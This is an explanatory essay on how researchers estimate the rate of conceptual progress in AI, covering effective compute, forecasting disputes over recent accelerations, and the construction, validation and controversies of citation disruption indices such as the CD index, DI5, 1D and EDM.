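# Measuring the rate of conceptual progress in AI research

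## What counts as conceptual progress, and why forecasters want its rate

Researchers who study the rate of conceptual progress in AI try to estimate how quickly the field produces new ideas about how learning systems work or how to build them. They draw on scientometrics, the quantitative study of science through its publications, and on a newer practice of estimating how much computing power a given level of AI performance requires. Many of the people who want this estimate are forecasters trying to predict how capable AI systems will be in two or ten years. They can't predict that from a performance curve alone, because performance can rise for several reasons.

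A developer can get a better model by buying more computing power, making many small refinements, or finding a new idea. Growth from computing power lasts as long as companies can keep paying for chips and electricity. More effort produces more refinements. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in training data look like things automated researchers could find by trial and error. If so, that source of progress would speed up once AI does the research. Progress from new ideas is less even. A new idea may lead to years of follow-up work or to a single improvement, and nobody knows how to schedule the next one.

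A dispute from late 2026 shows why forecasters need to know what caused an acceleration. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) proposed that two years of ordinary research had reached one model at the same moment, and that OpenAI had then used up some spare computing capacity. If so, the rapid fall will end once the backlog runs out. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024 and still running), suggested that Anthropic's capability scores began rising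 faster in late 2025 because of a single idea, large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which had sped up OpenAI about a year earlier. In that case the scores would keep rising at the new, faster rate, whereas an AI that speeds up its own development could increase the rate repeatedly.

### Papers, benchmarks and compute

A citation is one paper's reference to another, and a preprint is a paper its authors post online before peer review or without it. A benchmark is a standard test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists its four parts: a problem that specifies what the model must predict, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a scoring rule, and a public ranking. In MNIST, an old and famous benchmark, the problem is to name the handwritten digit in a small image.

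Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Patel and Han's experiments used up to 10^19. Most of Anthropic's frontier models of 2026 used no more than 10^26, according to a company statement that backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes. Raw operations miss half the story, since a better algorithm gets more out of each one. Forecasters therefore speak of effective compute, which is a product:

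effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026. It would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model using the 2025 algorithms, so the efficiency gain is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or about 3.3. Effective compute has grown tenfold, by a factor of 3 from extra operations and a factor of 3.3 from better algorithms.

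Estimates of the efficiency factor for real models vary widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that reaching the same capability takes around six times less compute each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) contrasts an older estimate of 3× a year with a range of 16× to 60× for 2023 to 2025, counting post-training. Even a precise figure would not be enough for forecasters, because it would combine the effects of new ideas and refinements.

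The two factors also depend on each other. Some algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a design that activates only part of the network for each input saves about 10% at 10^20 operations but gives a fourfold gain at 10^25. Testing ideas also takes compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45, so doubling research compute alone raises the pace by about 37%. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, likewise assume that spending on compute improves algorithms, so a slower build-out of chips would slow algorithmic progress too.

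Three shapes of growth recur in these forecasts. Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so each doubling takes as long as the last. In hyperbolic growth, the proportional growth rate rises with the level reached, so each doubling takes less time than the last and the formula becomes infinite at a finite date. Davidson explains that in many models of self-improving AI, the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research inputs determines whether progress explodes or fizzles out, so people argue hard over how to measure it.

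### Three kinds of contribution

A conceptual advance is a new idea about how learning systems work, or how to build them, that changes what later researchers do. An incremental improvement is a real gain that comes from refining or combining ideas already in use. A hype-driven claim gets more attention than its gains in independent tests justify.

*Position* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, proposes defining an idea as a claim about how or why a system behaves, with a stated scope. The idea should predict a "signature", a pattern that researchers can look for in a modern model with a tailored experiment. For example, the mixup technique trains a model on blends of two examples and their labels. The idea is that this makes the model behave almost linearly between examples. The signature is that its outputs change in roughly a straight line as one input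 is gradually blended into another, which anyone can check. Under this definition, a higher score with no such claim attached wouldn't count as an idea.

The size of a performance gain is weak evidence of whether it came from a new idea. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that raised a model's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, by about 27 percentage points. Roughly four-fifths of that gain came from adding a feedforward sublayer to each attention block. Such sublayers had been standard in Transformers since 2017, so the change greatly improved the model without contributing a new idea to the field.

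Hype is measured separately from novelty, by comparing the attention a paper gets with the gains that hold up later. A paper can therefore contain both a new idea and an inflated claim, and nobody can judge whether it is hyped on the day it is published.

### Four cases

The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is a conceptual advance by any reasonable standard. Its main predecessor in language modelling, the LSTM, reads a text one piece at a time and carries a running summary forward. A Transformer drops the summary and lets each position in the text draw directly on others through a mechanism called attention, so training can process a whole passage in parallel. Attention was already known, but building a model that relied on it without step-by-step reading was new, and most language research soon adopted the approach. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*,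 an essay on where efficiency gains have come from, credits the switch with a huge gain that grows with scale.

Chinchilla is a much harder case. A lab with a fixed amount of training compute can use it to train a larger model or to train on more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, fitted curves to many training runs and concluded that most of any extra compute should go toward a larger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They demonstrated this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that beat DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher at about the same training compute because it was trained on far more text.

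Commentators classify the Chinchilla result very differently. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats it as the correction of one long-standing mistake in the settings, which went unnoticed partly because it mattered little until training runs became very large. Diaz-Rodriguez lists it under "benchmark-driven engineering", work that pursues scores and leaves mechanism largely unexplained. However, Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, counts scaling laws, which include Chinchilla, among the few predictive frameworks in deep learning that extrapolate far beyond the data behind them.

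The definitions don't settle the disagreement over Chinchilla. It certainly changed what later researchers did, but it's less clear that it was a new idea. The idea of calculating the best split between model size and training data was already two years old, and the 2022 work gave a better answer to the same question. On a strict reading, it is therefore an incremental improvement, though one with more influence than most conceptual advances. Someone else could fairly say that "these models are starved of data" is an idea about how learning systems work. Patel and Han note that developers now train frontier models on up to 100 times more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends for their size, to make them cheaper to run. A tally of conceptual advances with only a few dozen entries could shift noticeably depending on how cases like this are classified.

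Suppose a team finds better settings for a standard optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, and reaches the same loss with a tenth less compute. If the saving holds up, this is an incremental improvement, and such savings add up. Patel and Han trained small models using recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found a 3.7-fold efficiency gain from all the model changes together, including optimizers, and a 12-fold gain from better data. They warn against judging model research by the smaller figure, because much of that research kept large training runs from breaking down. Incremental improvements can therefore be necessary for using more compute.

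The optimizer's saving might also be an illusion. If the team tuned its own version carefully but left the older method, the baseline, on default settings, the comparison mostly measures effort. A well-known example is generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which produce images by training a generating network against one that tries to spot fakes. After 2014, researchers published many GAN variants with better reported results. *Are GANs Created Equal?*, a 2017 study by Mario Lucic and colleagues that Nguyen cites, compared prominent variants under equal tuning budgets and found none that consistently beat the original. The claims of superiority had drawn more attention than the remaining gains justified. Yet one variant, the Wasserstein GAN, introduced a different way of measuring the distance between real and generated images that researchers went on using, so the idea may still count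 as an advance even though the performance claim was hype-driven.

### Benchmark scores, better methods and understanding

Much of the confusion in these cases comes from the word "progress". *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (Qiu, 2026) separates three meanings. Benchmark progress is a better score on a fixed dataset under a fixed protocol. Method progress is a better technique under stated conditions. Problem progress is a better understanding or solution of the real task. In image processing, a typical claim is a gain of 0.1 decibels in the fidelity of a restored picture. That gain may be valuable if it survives a demanding controlled comparison, but it may mean nothing if it came from extra data, extra compute or tuning to the test set.

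Freiesleben and Zezulka identify what must be true for a score to support a larger conclusion. To infer how a model will do on new examples of the same kind, researchers need enough evaluation data that the model hasn't trained on, drawn independently from one source. To say that rising scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, show progress in image classification, they also need evidence, which a leaderboard doesn't provide, that success carries over to other image datasets and that ImageNet captures what "image classification" means.

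Understanding can lag far behind progress in methods and performance. Nguyen argues that deep learning differs from older sciences because researchers optimize the same score they use to judge a system, so systems improve without anyone having a theory of them. The Transformer, for example, was a large advance in method that came with little explanation of why it worked so well. Understanding can also advance without better benchmark scores. Diaz-Rodriguez points to the neural tangent kernel, a result showing that extremely wide networks train in a simple, almost linear way. Researchers then found the predicted behaviour early in the training of real networks.

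For forecasting, both new explanations and new ways of building systems count as conceptual progress. Diaz-Rodriguez would treat explanation as central, but a forecaster who ignored new methods because nobody could explain them would have missed the Transformer. Benchmark progress is rather weak evidence of a conceptual advance.

### Four tests for an instrument

A measure of conceptual progress should track ideas rather than attention. The two can easily differ in AI because researchers usually have to show that they beat the state of the art, so a method can keep collecting citations as a baseline long after people have stopped building on it.

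Measuring a rate also requires comparing results across years, but benchmarks saturate and metrics change. The best methods now reach about 99.87% on MNIST, which leaves almost no room to measure further advances of any kind. Even pretraining loss, which looks like a physical quantity, depends on how a tokenizer splits text into units. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's published series may not correct for a change in tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

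Coverage is another problem. Mowshowitz observes that loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the models improved greatly through later stages of training. A measure based on pretraining alone would have shown almost no progress. Secrecy leaves a larger gap. Kaplan (2026), now writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, concedes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share their loss data, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, hesitated before publishing OpenAI's because it shows competitors where the company stands. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help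 other developers move faster. Those are presumably the ideas that a measure of conceptual progress ought to count, and a measure built on published papers will miss them.

Finally, the result has to arrive in time to inform a forecast. Davidson guesses that AI companies estimate their own efficiency gains every few months, whereas a score based on citations can't be calculated until later papers appear. But an early measurement can underestimate an advance. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM widens with scale, so even a careful comparison on the small training runs of 2018 would have understated its value.

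## How citation disruption indices work and what they detect

A citation count measures how much attention a paper has drawn, but not whether it changed the direction of later work. Disruption indices use the same data to estimate this by checking whether people who cite the paper also cite the older work it cites. If they don't, the paper has probably replaced the older work for their purposes.

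### The formula

The original index, the CD index, comes from research on patents. Funk and Owen-Smith (2017) introduced it in *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change* to separate inventions that make existing technology more useful from those that make it obsolete. In 2019, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans applied it to scientific papers.

To score a focal paper, one collects every later paper that cites it, cites any of its references, or does both. Each of these later papers gets a mark:

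- +1 if it cites the focal paper and none of the focal paper's references
- −1 if it cites the focal paper and at least one of those references
- 0 if it cites at least one of the references but not the focal paper

Funk and Owen-Smith write the mark as f − 2fb, where f is 1 if the later work cites the focal one and b is 1 if it cites any of the references. The index is the average mark. If n_f, n_b and n_k are the numbers of later papers in the three groups, in the order of the list, the marks add up to n_f − n_b, and so:

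D = (n_f − n_b) / (n_f + n_b + n_k)

A score of 1 means that every later paper citing the focal paper or its references cites the focal paper and none of the references. A score of −1 means that every such paper cites the focal paper together with at least one of its references.

Suppose 60 later papers cite only the focal paper, 20 cite both it and its references, and 120 cite only the references. Then D = (60 − 20)/200 = 0.20. Now suppose the focal paper had one more reference, to a famous paper that 300 other papers cite without citing the focal paper. The denominator grows to 500 and D falls to 0.08, although the focal paper's argument is the same. The actual drop would probably be larger, because some of the 60 papers are likely to cite the famous paper too. If 20 of them do, they move from n_f to n_b, and D falls to zero.

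This happens with real papers too. *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2023) describes a case in which deleting a single much-cited reference moved a 2015 paper's score from −0.54 to −0.18.

Rearranging the formula shows why one reference can matter so much:

D = [(n_f − n_b) / (n_f + n_b)] × 1 / [1 + n_k / (n_f + n_b)]

The first factor depends only on papers that cite the focal paper, and in the example it is 0.5. The second shrinks as the references become more cited relative to the focal paper. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and its Most Cited Reference* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) found that a paper's most-cited reference typically receives about 40% of all citations to its references. Among 22 million papers with at least ten citations, that top reference had a median of 119 times as many citations as the paper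 itself. Almost every score is therefore close to zero, and a high score usually means that a paper has overtaken its most-cited reference in citations.

The term n_k also moves the scores of consolidating papers in the wrong direction. A paper with n_f = 10, n_b = 90 and n_k = 0 scores −0.80. If another 100 papers cite its references but not the paper itself, its score rises to −0.40, so it looks less consolidating because people kept using the older work.

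Funk and Owen-Smith checked their index against well-known patents. A Monsanto patent on a herbicide-resistant soybean scored −0.85. Later patents cited it 150 times, always together with its predecessors. A patent on inserting foreign genes into cells, one of the foundations of biotechnology, scored 0.70 after five years. The patent on the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method of copying DNA, scored the maximum of 1.00, but it cited no earlier patents, so n_b and n_k had to be zero. A trivial patent with an empty reference list would have scored the same after a single citation.

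Gaps in a database can have the same effect. Leibel and Bornmann report that 27.5% of the papers studied in a Chinese social science index scored exactly 1, partly because the index didn't record their references to work in English.

### Watson and Crick against Kohn and Sham

*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) illustrates the index with two papers that led to Nobel Prizes. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scored 0.62 over its first five years. It made Linus Pauling's rival triple-helix model obsolete, so biologists had little reason to cite that model afterwards. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper scored −0.22. It used established theorems to build a practical method for calculating the electronic structure of matter, so people who used the method kept citing the theorems. Both papers received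 more than a hundred citations in five years.

Park and colleagues think −0.22 is the right score for Kohn and Sham, since they treat consolidation as a kind of breakthrough and say that both papers were important. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) defend that reading in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, using 511 Nobel papers, 107 of which (21%) scored below zero. Nobel papers were more than ten times as likely as ordinary papers to have the highest scores, but also three to six times as likely to have strongly negative ones. On this view, the sign of the score gives the direction of an advance, and its distance from zero gives the importance.

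For someone counting conceptual advances, though, the low score is a failure. Kohn and Sham had a new idea that changed what later researchers did, but a tally of high-scoring papers would leave it out. Using the size of the score and ignoring its sign would include it. But because of the second factor in the rearranged formula, a paper can score far from zero only if it has many citations relative to its references, so the size of D is partly a citation count.

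### Variants of the index

Researchers have proposed many repairs, and the simplest choice is how long to count citations. A five-year window, often written CD5, counts only those from the first five years. Watson and Crick's score rises from 0.62 to 0.96 when all later citations count, and the score of Google's PageRank patent rose from 0.16 after five years to 0.37 by 2010. Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, compared five-year and ten-year scores for about six million papers and found that more than 60% scored higher at ten years. A forecaster may therefore have to wait a decade for a settled score.

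The 5 in DI5 refers to a number of cited references, not years. DI5 counts a later paper in n_b only if it cites at least five of the focal paper's references, so citing one famous work no longer counts as dependence. Another variant ignores the most-cited 3% of references. Others drop n_k, which removes the backwards effect on consolidating papers.

The table shows three versions applied to the invented example, assuming that 5 of the 20 papers in n_b cite at least five of the references.

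| Version | Original example | Famous reference added | Famous reference added, and 20 of the 60 papers cite it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original index | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| DI5 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Without n_k | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

An extra reference can still affect all three. Dropping n_k also discards information. If ten people cite a new paper without citing its references, while thousands carry on with the old method, the paper scores 1 even though it has displaced little.

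Another fix measures consolidation and disruption separately, as n_b and n_f each divided by the same total, so one paper can score high on both. Leibel and Bornmann give the example of digital photography, which built on electronics and displaced chemical film.

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, found that the average disruption score falls steeply as reference lists grow to about 30 entries, then flattens out near zero. They found the same pattern in randomized citation networks that contained no disruption. Their alternative, 1D, is the newest and most disputed variant. It calculates a score against one reference at a time and averages the results. With it, they reversed a famous finding by Wu, Wang and Evans that small teams disrupt more than large ones.

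Lin, Yang and Wu replied that 1D is also biased by construction. Against a single reference, the focal paper can score below zero only if more than half of the papers citing it also cite that reference. This is impossible if the reference has fewer than half as many citations as the focal paper. Most reference lists contain many little-cited papers, each of which raises the average. Their example is a 1995 paper on Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter in which very cold atoms behave as one. The paper reported producing it in sodium, soon after another team had done so in rubidium. It scores −0.55 on the original index and +0.61 on 1D.

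Zhou and colleagues found problems with both scores. The original score falls as the reference list gets longer, and 1D rises with it even more strongly. 1D also ranks review articles, which mostly summarize other people's work, as more disruptive on average than original research. Lin, Yang and Wu argue persuasively that 1D is biased, but the original index still has the arithmetic problem shown in the worked example.

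### Learning a paper's past and future

All these versions count papers one citation step away. The embedding disruptiveness measure (EDM) uses the wider citation network. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn presented it in a 2025 preprint, *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, which *Science Advances* published in 2026, according to *Machine learning rewrites the rules for measuring scientific disruption* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026).

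The method is based on software that learns the meaning of words from their neighbours in sentences, but it uses random walks through the citation network instead of sentences. For each walk, a program starts at a paper, picks one of its references at random, then one of that paper's references, and so on back in time. It repeats this from every paper in the network.

The program then learns two lists of 100 numbers, or vectors, for each paper. The past vector p represents what the paper drew on, and the future vector f represents the work that drew on it. Training adjusts the vectors so that they predict which papers turn up within five steps further along a walk. The probability of meeting paper j after paper i is:

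Pr(j | i) = exp(f_j · p_i) / Σ_k exp(f_k · p_i)

The dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, which gives a large number when they point the same way. The sum in the denominator runs over all papers. To make good predictions, the program has to turn each paper's past vector toward the future vectors of its ancestors, and its future vector toward the past vectors of its descendants. If the descendants still lean on the ancestors, the paper's own two vectors end up close together. If they have moved on, the vectors point in different directions. The score is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

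EDM = 1 − (f · p) / (|f| |p|)

The cosine distance between two vectors is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Dividing by the vectors' lengths matters because a vector's length partly reflects how often the paper appears in the walks, which depends on its popularity.

The EDM's advantage is clearest when two teams make the same discovery. In November 1974, groups led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced a new particle, the J/psi meson, in the same issue of a physics journal, and their papers cited each other. Later physicists cited both. Because each paper is among the other's references, the CD index counts those later citations as dependence on older work. Kim and colleagues calculated that the two mutual citations lowered the papers' CD scores from 0.085 and 0.80 to −0.11 and −0.64. On the EDM the papers scored 0.99 and 0.97, within the top 5% and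 7%. Similarly, Peter Higgs's 1964 paper on why particles have mass fell from 0.28 to −0.27 on the CD index because it cited a paper by François Englert and Robert Brout, who had reached the idea independently.

This complicates the defence of negative scores. The index can't show whether the sodium paper on Bose–Einstein condensation scored −0.55 because it consolidated the rubidium result or because two teams were racing toward the same goal and the slower one cited the faster.

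Papers that play the same role should also have similar future vectors. Kim and colleagues looked for physics papers from the same year whose future vectors were closest to each other, and checked the 80 most-cited candidates by hand. Sixty-four were cases of a shared breakthrough, but in 30 of these the same authors had spread one discovery over several papers.

Every EDM score depends on the whole citation network, so calculating a paper's score as of an earlier year requires retraining on the citations available then. This is a serious drawback for measuring a rate. The EDM also excludes papers with no references or no citations, and its scores are unreliable for papers with only a few of either.

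### Tests against prizes and expert opinion

Most validation studies check whether an index gives higher scores to papers that experts admire. The results for Nobel papers are inconsistent. Wu, Wang and Evans reported a mean of 0.10 for 877 of them, which would rank in the top 2% of all papers. A later study covered in Leibel and Bornmann's review paired 557 Nobel papers with others from the same journals and found no difference (0.236 against 0.239). Another compared prize papers with papers that had similar citation counts and found the prize papers less disruptive, with a clear difference on DI5. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) used a five-year window and reported a mean of 0.02, which is around the top 7%, though most Nobel papers scored below zero.

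The indices perform better on physics milestones, which journal editors choose for their lasting influence. Leibel and Bornmann describe a comparison of 39 milestone papers from *Physical Review Letters* with similar papers from the same journal. The milestones scored 0.15 higher on the original index and 0.24 higher on DI5, which are large gaps given that most papers score near zero. In a second comparison, with 21 milestones from a sister journal, the gaps were only 0.03 and 0.08, and only the DI5 gap was statistically significant.

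Two of the 2026 studies used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen prize-winning paper scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Honoured papers | Original index, Huang and Xie | Original index, Zhou and colleagues | DI5, Zhou and colleagues | 1D, Zhou and colleagues | Citation count, Zhou and colleagues |
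|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Lasker Awards (medicine) | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Nobel Prize | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Physics milestones | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| *Science* breakthroughs of the year | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The original index does badly on the *Science* breakthroughs in both studies, and its other results depend heavily on which papers and database the researchers used. Huang and Xie also tested computer science papers that had won "test of time" awards, and the original index reached only 0.55 on them. DI5 and 1D do much better, but a plain citation count beats every index in every row.

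The results in that last column depend as much on the prizes as on the indices, because prize papers are famous and any measure related to fame will pick them out. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tested whether combining an index with citation counts works better than citation counts alone. None of their eight indices improved the results for the Nobel Prize or the *Science* breakthroughs. Five improved them by more than 1% for the Turing Award, but that set has just 35 papers, and all five had failed the simpler test of beating chance on every set. Zhou and colleagues concede that a prize list is a poor benchmark, much as a school fitness test shouldn't be judged by whether it identifies future world champions.

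Kim and colleagues put citation counts, the EDM and the CD index into one statistical model. A rise of ten percentile points on the EDM multiplied the odds of being a Nobel paper by 1.34 and of being a physics milestone by 1.23. The CD index had no significant effect on either. Citations mattered far more. An increase in citations that Kim and colleagues describe as roughly a doubling multiplied the odds by 5.55 for Nobel papers and 6.14 for milestones. The EDM seems to add some information about importance that citation counts don't capture, but not much.

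Asking experts about disruption directly is a better test than looking at prizes. Lin, Li and Wu reanalysed a survey in which 20 scholars named papers that had disrupted or consolidated their fields, giving 190 responses. The papers the scholars called disruptive had an average index of 0.21, in the top 1%, and those they called consolidating averaged −0.011, in the bottom 13%. The index separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.83. This is the best evidence that the original index measures what its designers intended, though the panel was small and the organizers had shown the scholars an example of each type.

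In *Do disruption index indicators measure what they propose to measure?*, Bornmann, Devarakonda and colleagues (2019) used a much larger set of expert opinions. These were tags, such as "new finding" or "confirmation", that biomedical specialists had attached to 120,179 recommended papers. In the expanded version that Leibel and Bornmann summarize, DI5 moved in the expected direction for six of eight tags, and the original index did so for five. However, papers tagged "new finding" tended to have lower scores on both indices.

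### Displacement and new ideas

Together these tests support the fairly narrow claim that a high score is decent evidence that later authors cite a paper in place of its best-known predecessor. Experts often agree that such papers broke with earlier work. Lin, Li and Wu report that 52% of highly disruptive, well-cited papers belong to the same field as their most-cited reference, against 1.4% by chance. This fits the idea that a new answer is replacing an old answer to the same question.

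But nobody has validated the index as a measure of conceptual content. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, argue that it records a change in bibliographies, which can have many causes. A paper cited three times scores 0.33 if two of the citing papers cite none of its references, the third cites at least one, and no other paper cites those references. When they reanalysed the data behind a 2026 article in *Science*, the countries with the largest share of papers scoring above zero were Iraq, at 57.5%, and Nigeria, at 56%. China had 26.9%. They suggest that authors in smaller research systems may be replacing international references with local ones. It's hard to believe that these figures rank countries by their output of new ideas.

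It is unclear which kinds of new idea the index favours. Leibel and Bornmann cite a study of highly cited classics in which new methods tended to go with higher scores, and new theories and new results with lower ones. In a survey of Japanese life scientists, researchers who rated their own dissertations as theoretically original had more disruptive papers, but methodological originality made no difference. If the first result is right, the index would tend to favour a new way of building something over a new explanation of why it works, whereas the second result implies the opposite.

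## Is research in general becoming less disruptive?

Much of the argument over the best-known result in this literature is about whether a given CD index score means the same thing in different years. If a score of 0.1 was easier to reach in 1990 than in 2025, the index could still sort the papers of 1990 well, but it would be useless to a forecaster who wants a rate of progress.

The result comes from the 2023 *Nature* article in which Park, Leahey and Funk compared Watson and Crick with Kohn and Sham. They scored about 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 in the Web of Science, a commercial citation database, and 3.9 million US patents from 1976 to 2010, counting citations from the first five years. They checked the result on another 20 million papers from four other databases, which brought the total to 45 million. Average scores fell in every field. These are the fields with the smallest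 and largest percentage declines:

| Field | Average at start | Average in 2010 | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, social sciences (from 1945) | 0.52 | 0.04 | 91.9% |
| Papers, physical sciences (from 1945) | 0.36 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Patents, computers and communications (from 1980) | 0.30 | 0.06 | 78.7% |
| Patents, drugs and medical (from 1980) | 0.38 | 0.03 | 91.5% |

Most of the fall happened early. The averages for patents began to level off between 2000 and 2005, and those for papers in the life and physical sciences had declined only slowly since about 1980. The data stop in 2010, before the deep learning boom.

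Park, Leahey and Funk also counted highly disruptive works by dividing the positive scores into four equal bands. The yearly number of works in each of the top three bands (scores above 0.25) barely changed, although the total number of papers and patents grew enormously. The fields that produced these works changed considerably over the decades. The steady counts got less attention than the overall decline, which The Economist summed up by saying that disruptiveness had "fallen off a cliff".

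### Records without references

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argue that the apparent decline was created by records without references, which score 1 after a single citation. If 30% of the records from an early year lack references and score 1, while the others average 0.02, the overall average is 0.31. If better record-keeping then cuts that 30% to 3%, the average falls to 0.05 without any change in the science.

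Holst and colleagues found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a disruption score of exactly 1 in the data behind the 2023 article. A bug in the plotting software had hidden them from two of its charts, but the averages included them. Without these papers and patents, the decline for papers almost vanished and the decline for patents shrank substantially. Holst and colleagues couldn't tell from the Web of Science data which of the papers lacked references, so they used SciSciNet, a free database, where 97% of the papers scoring 1 had none on record. They then checked the original documents of 100 such papers and 100 such patents, and found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents.

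This weakens the evidence for a steady count of highly disruptive works as well as for a falling average. Records with a false score of 1 fall in the top band, so they may make up part of that count.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that the critics' own data are worse. They matched SciSciNet to other databases and found that the critics' sample included at least 2.8 million editorials, letters, obituaries and similar items, along with 456 *For Dummies* guides and some Captain Underpants books. Such items have no references by nature. Non-research items fell from 40% to 8% of the sample between 1945 and 2010, which would by itself lower average disruptiveness. They also looked up the 100 papers from the hand check in the Web of Science, which held 48 of them. It had recorded the references of 45 correctly, and the 2023 study had excluded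 the other three.

That is a good answer to the hand check of papers, but it doesn't cover the patents, which came from the same public database the original team used. Park and colleagues also object to excluding every work without references, because some are landmarks, such as Dennis Gabor's 1948 paper on holography.

Park and colleagues base their main argument on a regression that Holst and colleagues had proposed, which has a separate term for works with no references. When Park and colleagues ran it on their own data, the score for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, and the score for patents fell by 0.155 between 1980 and 2010. They say the drop for papers equals the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one, but that comparison is unreliable because estimates of the average score for Nobel-winning papers range from 0.02 to 0.24.

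With more than 20 million papers, almost any difference is statistically significant, so the size of the remaining decline matters more. It is 0.082 for papers, about a fifth of the raw falls in the table above, and 0.155 for patents, roughly half. The model also adjusts for other things, including the number of references, so missing records may not account for all of the difference between the raw and adjusted declines. Both sides seem partly right, since a decline remains but is far smaller than the one that made headlines.

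The two teams also disagree about a test with shuffled citations. In 2023 Park, Leahey and Funk randomly swapped citations between papers, keeping each paper's number of references and citations the same, and reported that real scores fell further and further below the shuffled ones. Holst and colleagues replied that the shuffled average falls almost in step with the real one, because a record without references still has none after the shuffle. Park and colleagues answered with the variant that leaves out n_k, where the real average falls while the shuffled one stays flat. But after random swaps, hardly any papers cite both a paper and its references, so the shuffled average stays close to 1 and would probably look flat almost regardless of how science had changed.

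*Nature* published the critique and a reply on August 12, 2026, about three years after the critics first submitted their paper. The critique's new title, *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*, is milder than the preprint's. But Vincent Ginis, who led the work, said in a statement from VUB, the critics' university in Brussels, that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, though this doesn't show that science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, announced that the finding had held up when tested with its critics' own tools.

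Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, point out that the original team wasn't allowed to share its Web of Science data, which is why the critics used another database. Holst and colleagues say they later reconstructed the original data. Russell Funk told The Economist that Holst's group had done so improperly.

### Longer reference lists

The second objection would apply even to a perfect database. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, start from the growth in the average paper's reference list, from about 9 references in the 1960s to 23 in the 2000s. They compare this to printing money, which raises prices without making anyone richer.

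Longer reference lists affect the score through the second factor in the rearranged formula, which shrinks as n_k grows relative to the number of papers citing the focal paper. Suppose n papers appear each year with r references apiece. The number of citations that can fall on the focal paper's references grows with n × r, while the number of papers citing the focal paper grows only with n, because each can cite it just once. The ratio of the two therefore grows with r. If longer lists raise the ratio from 10 to 20, every score shrinks by almost half.

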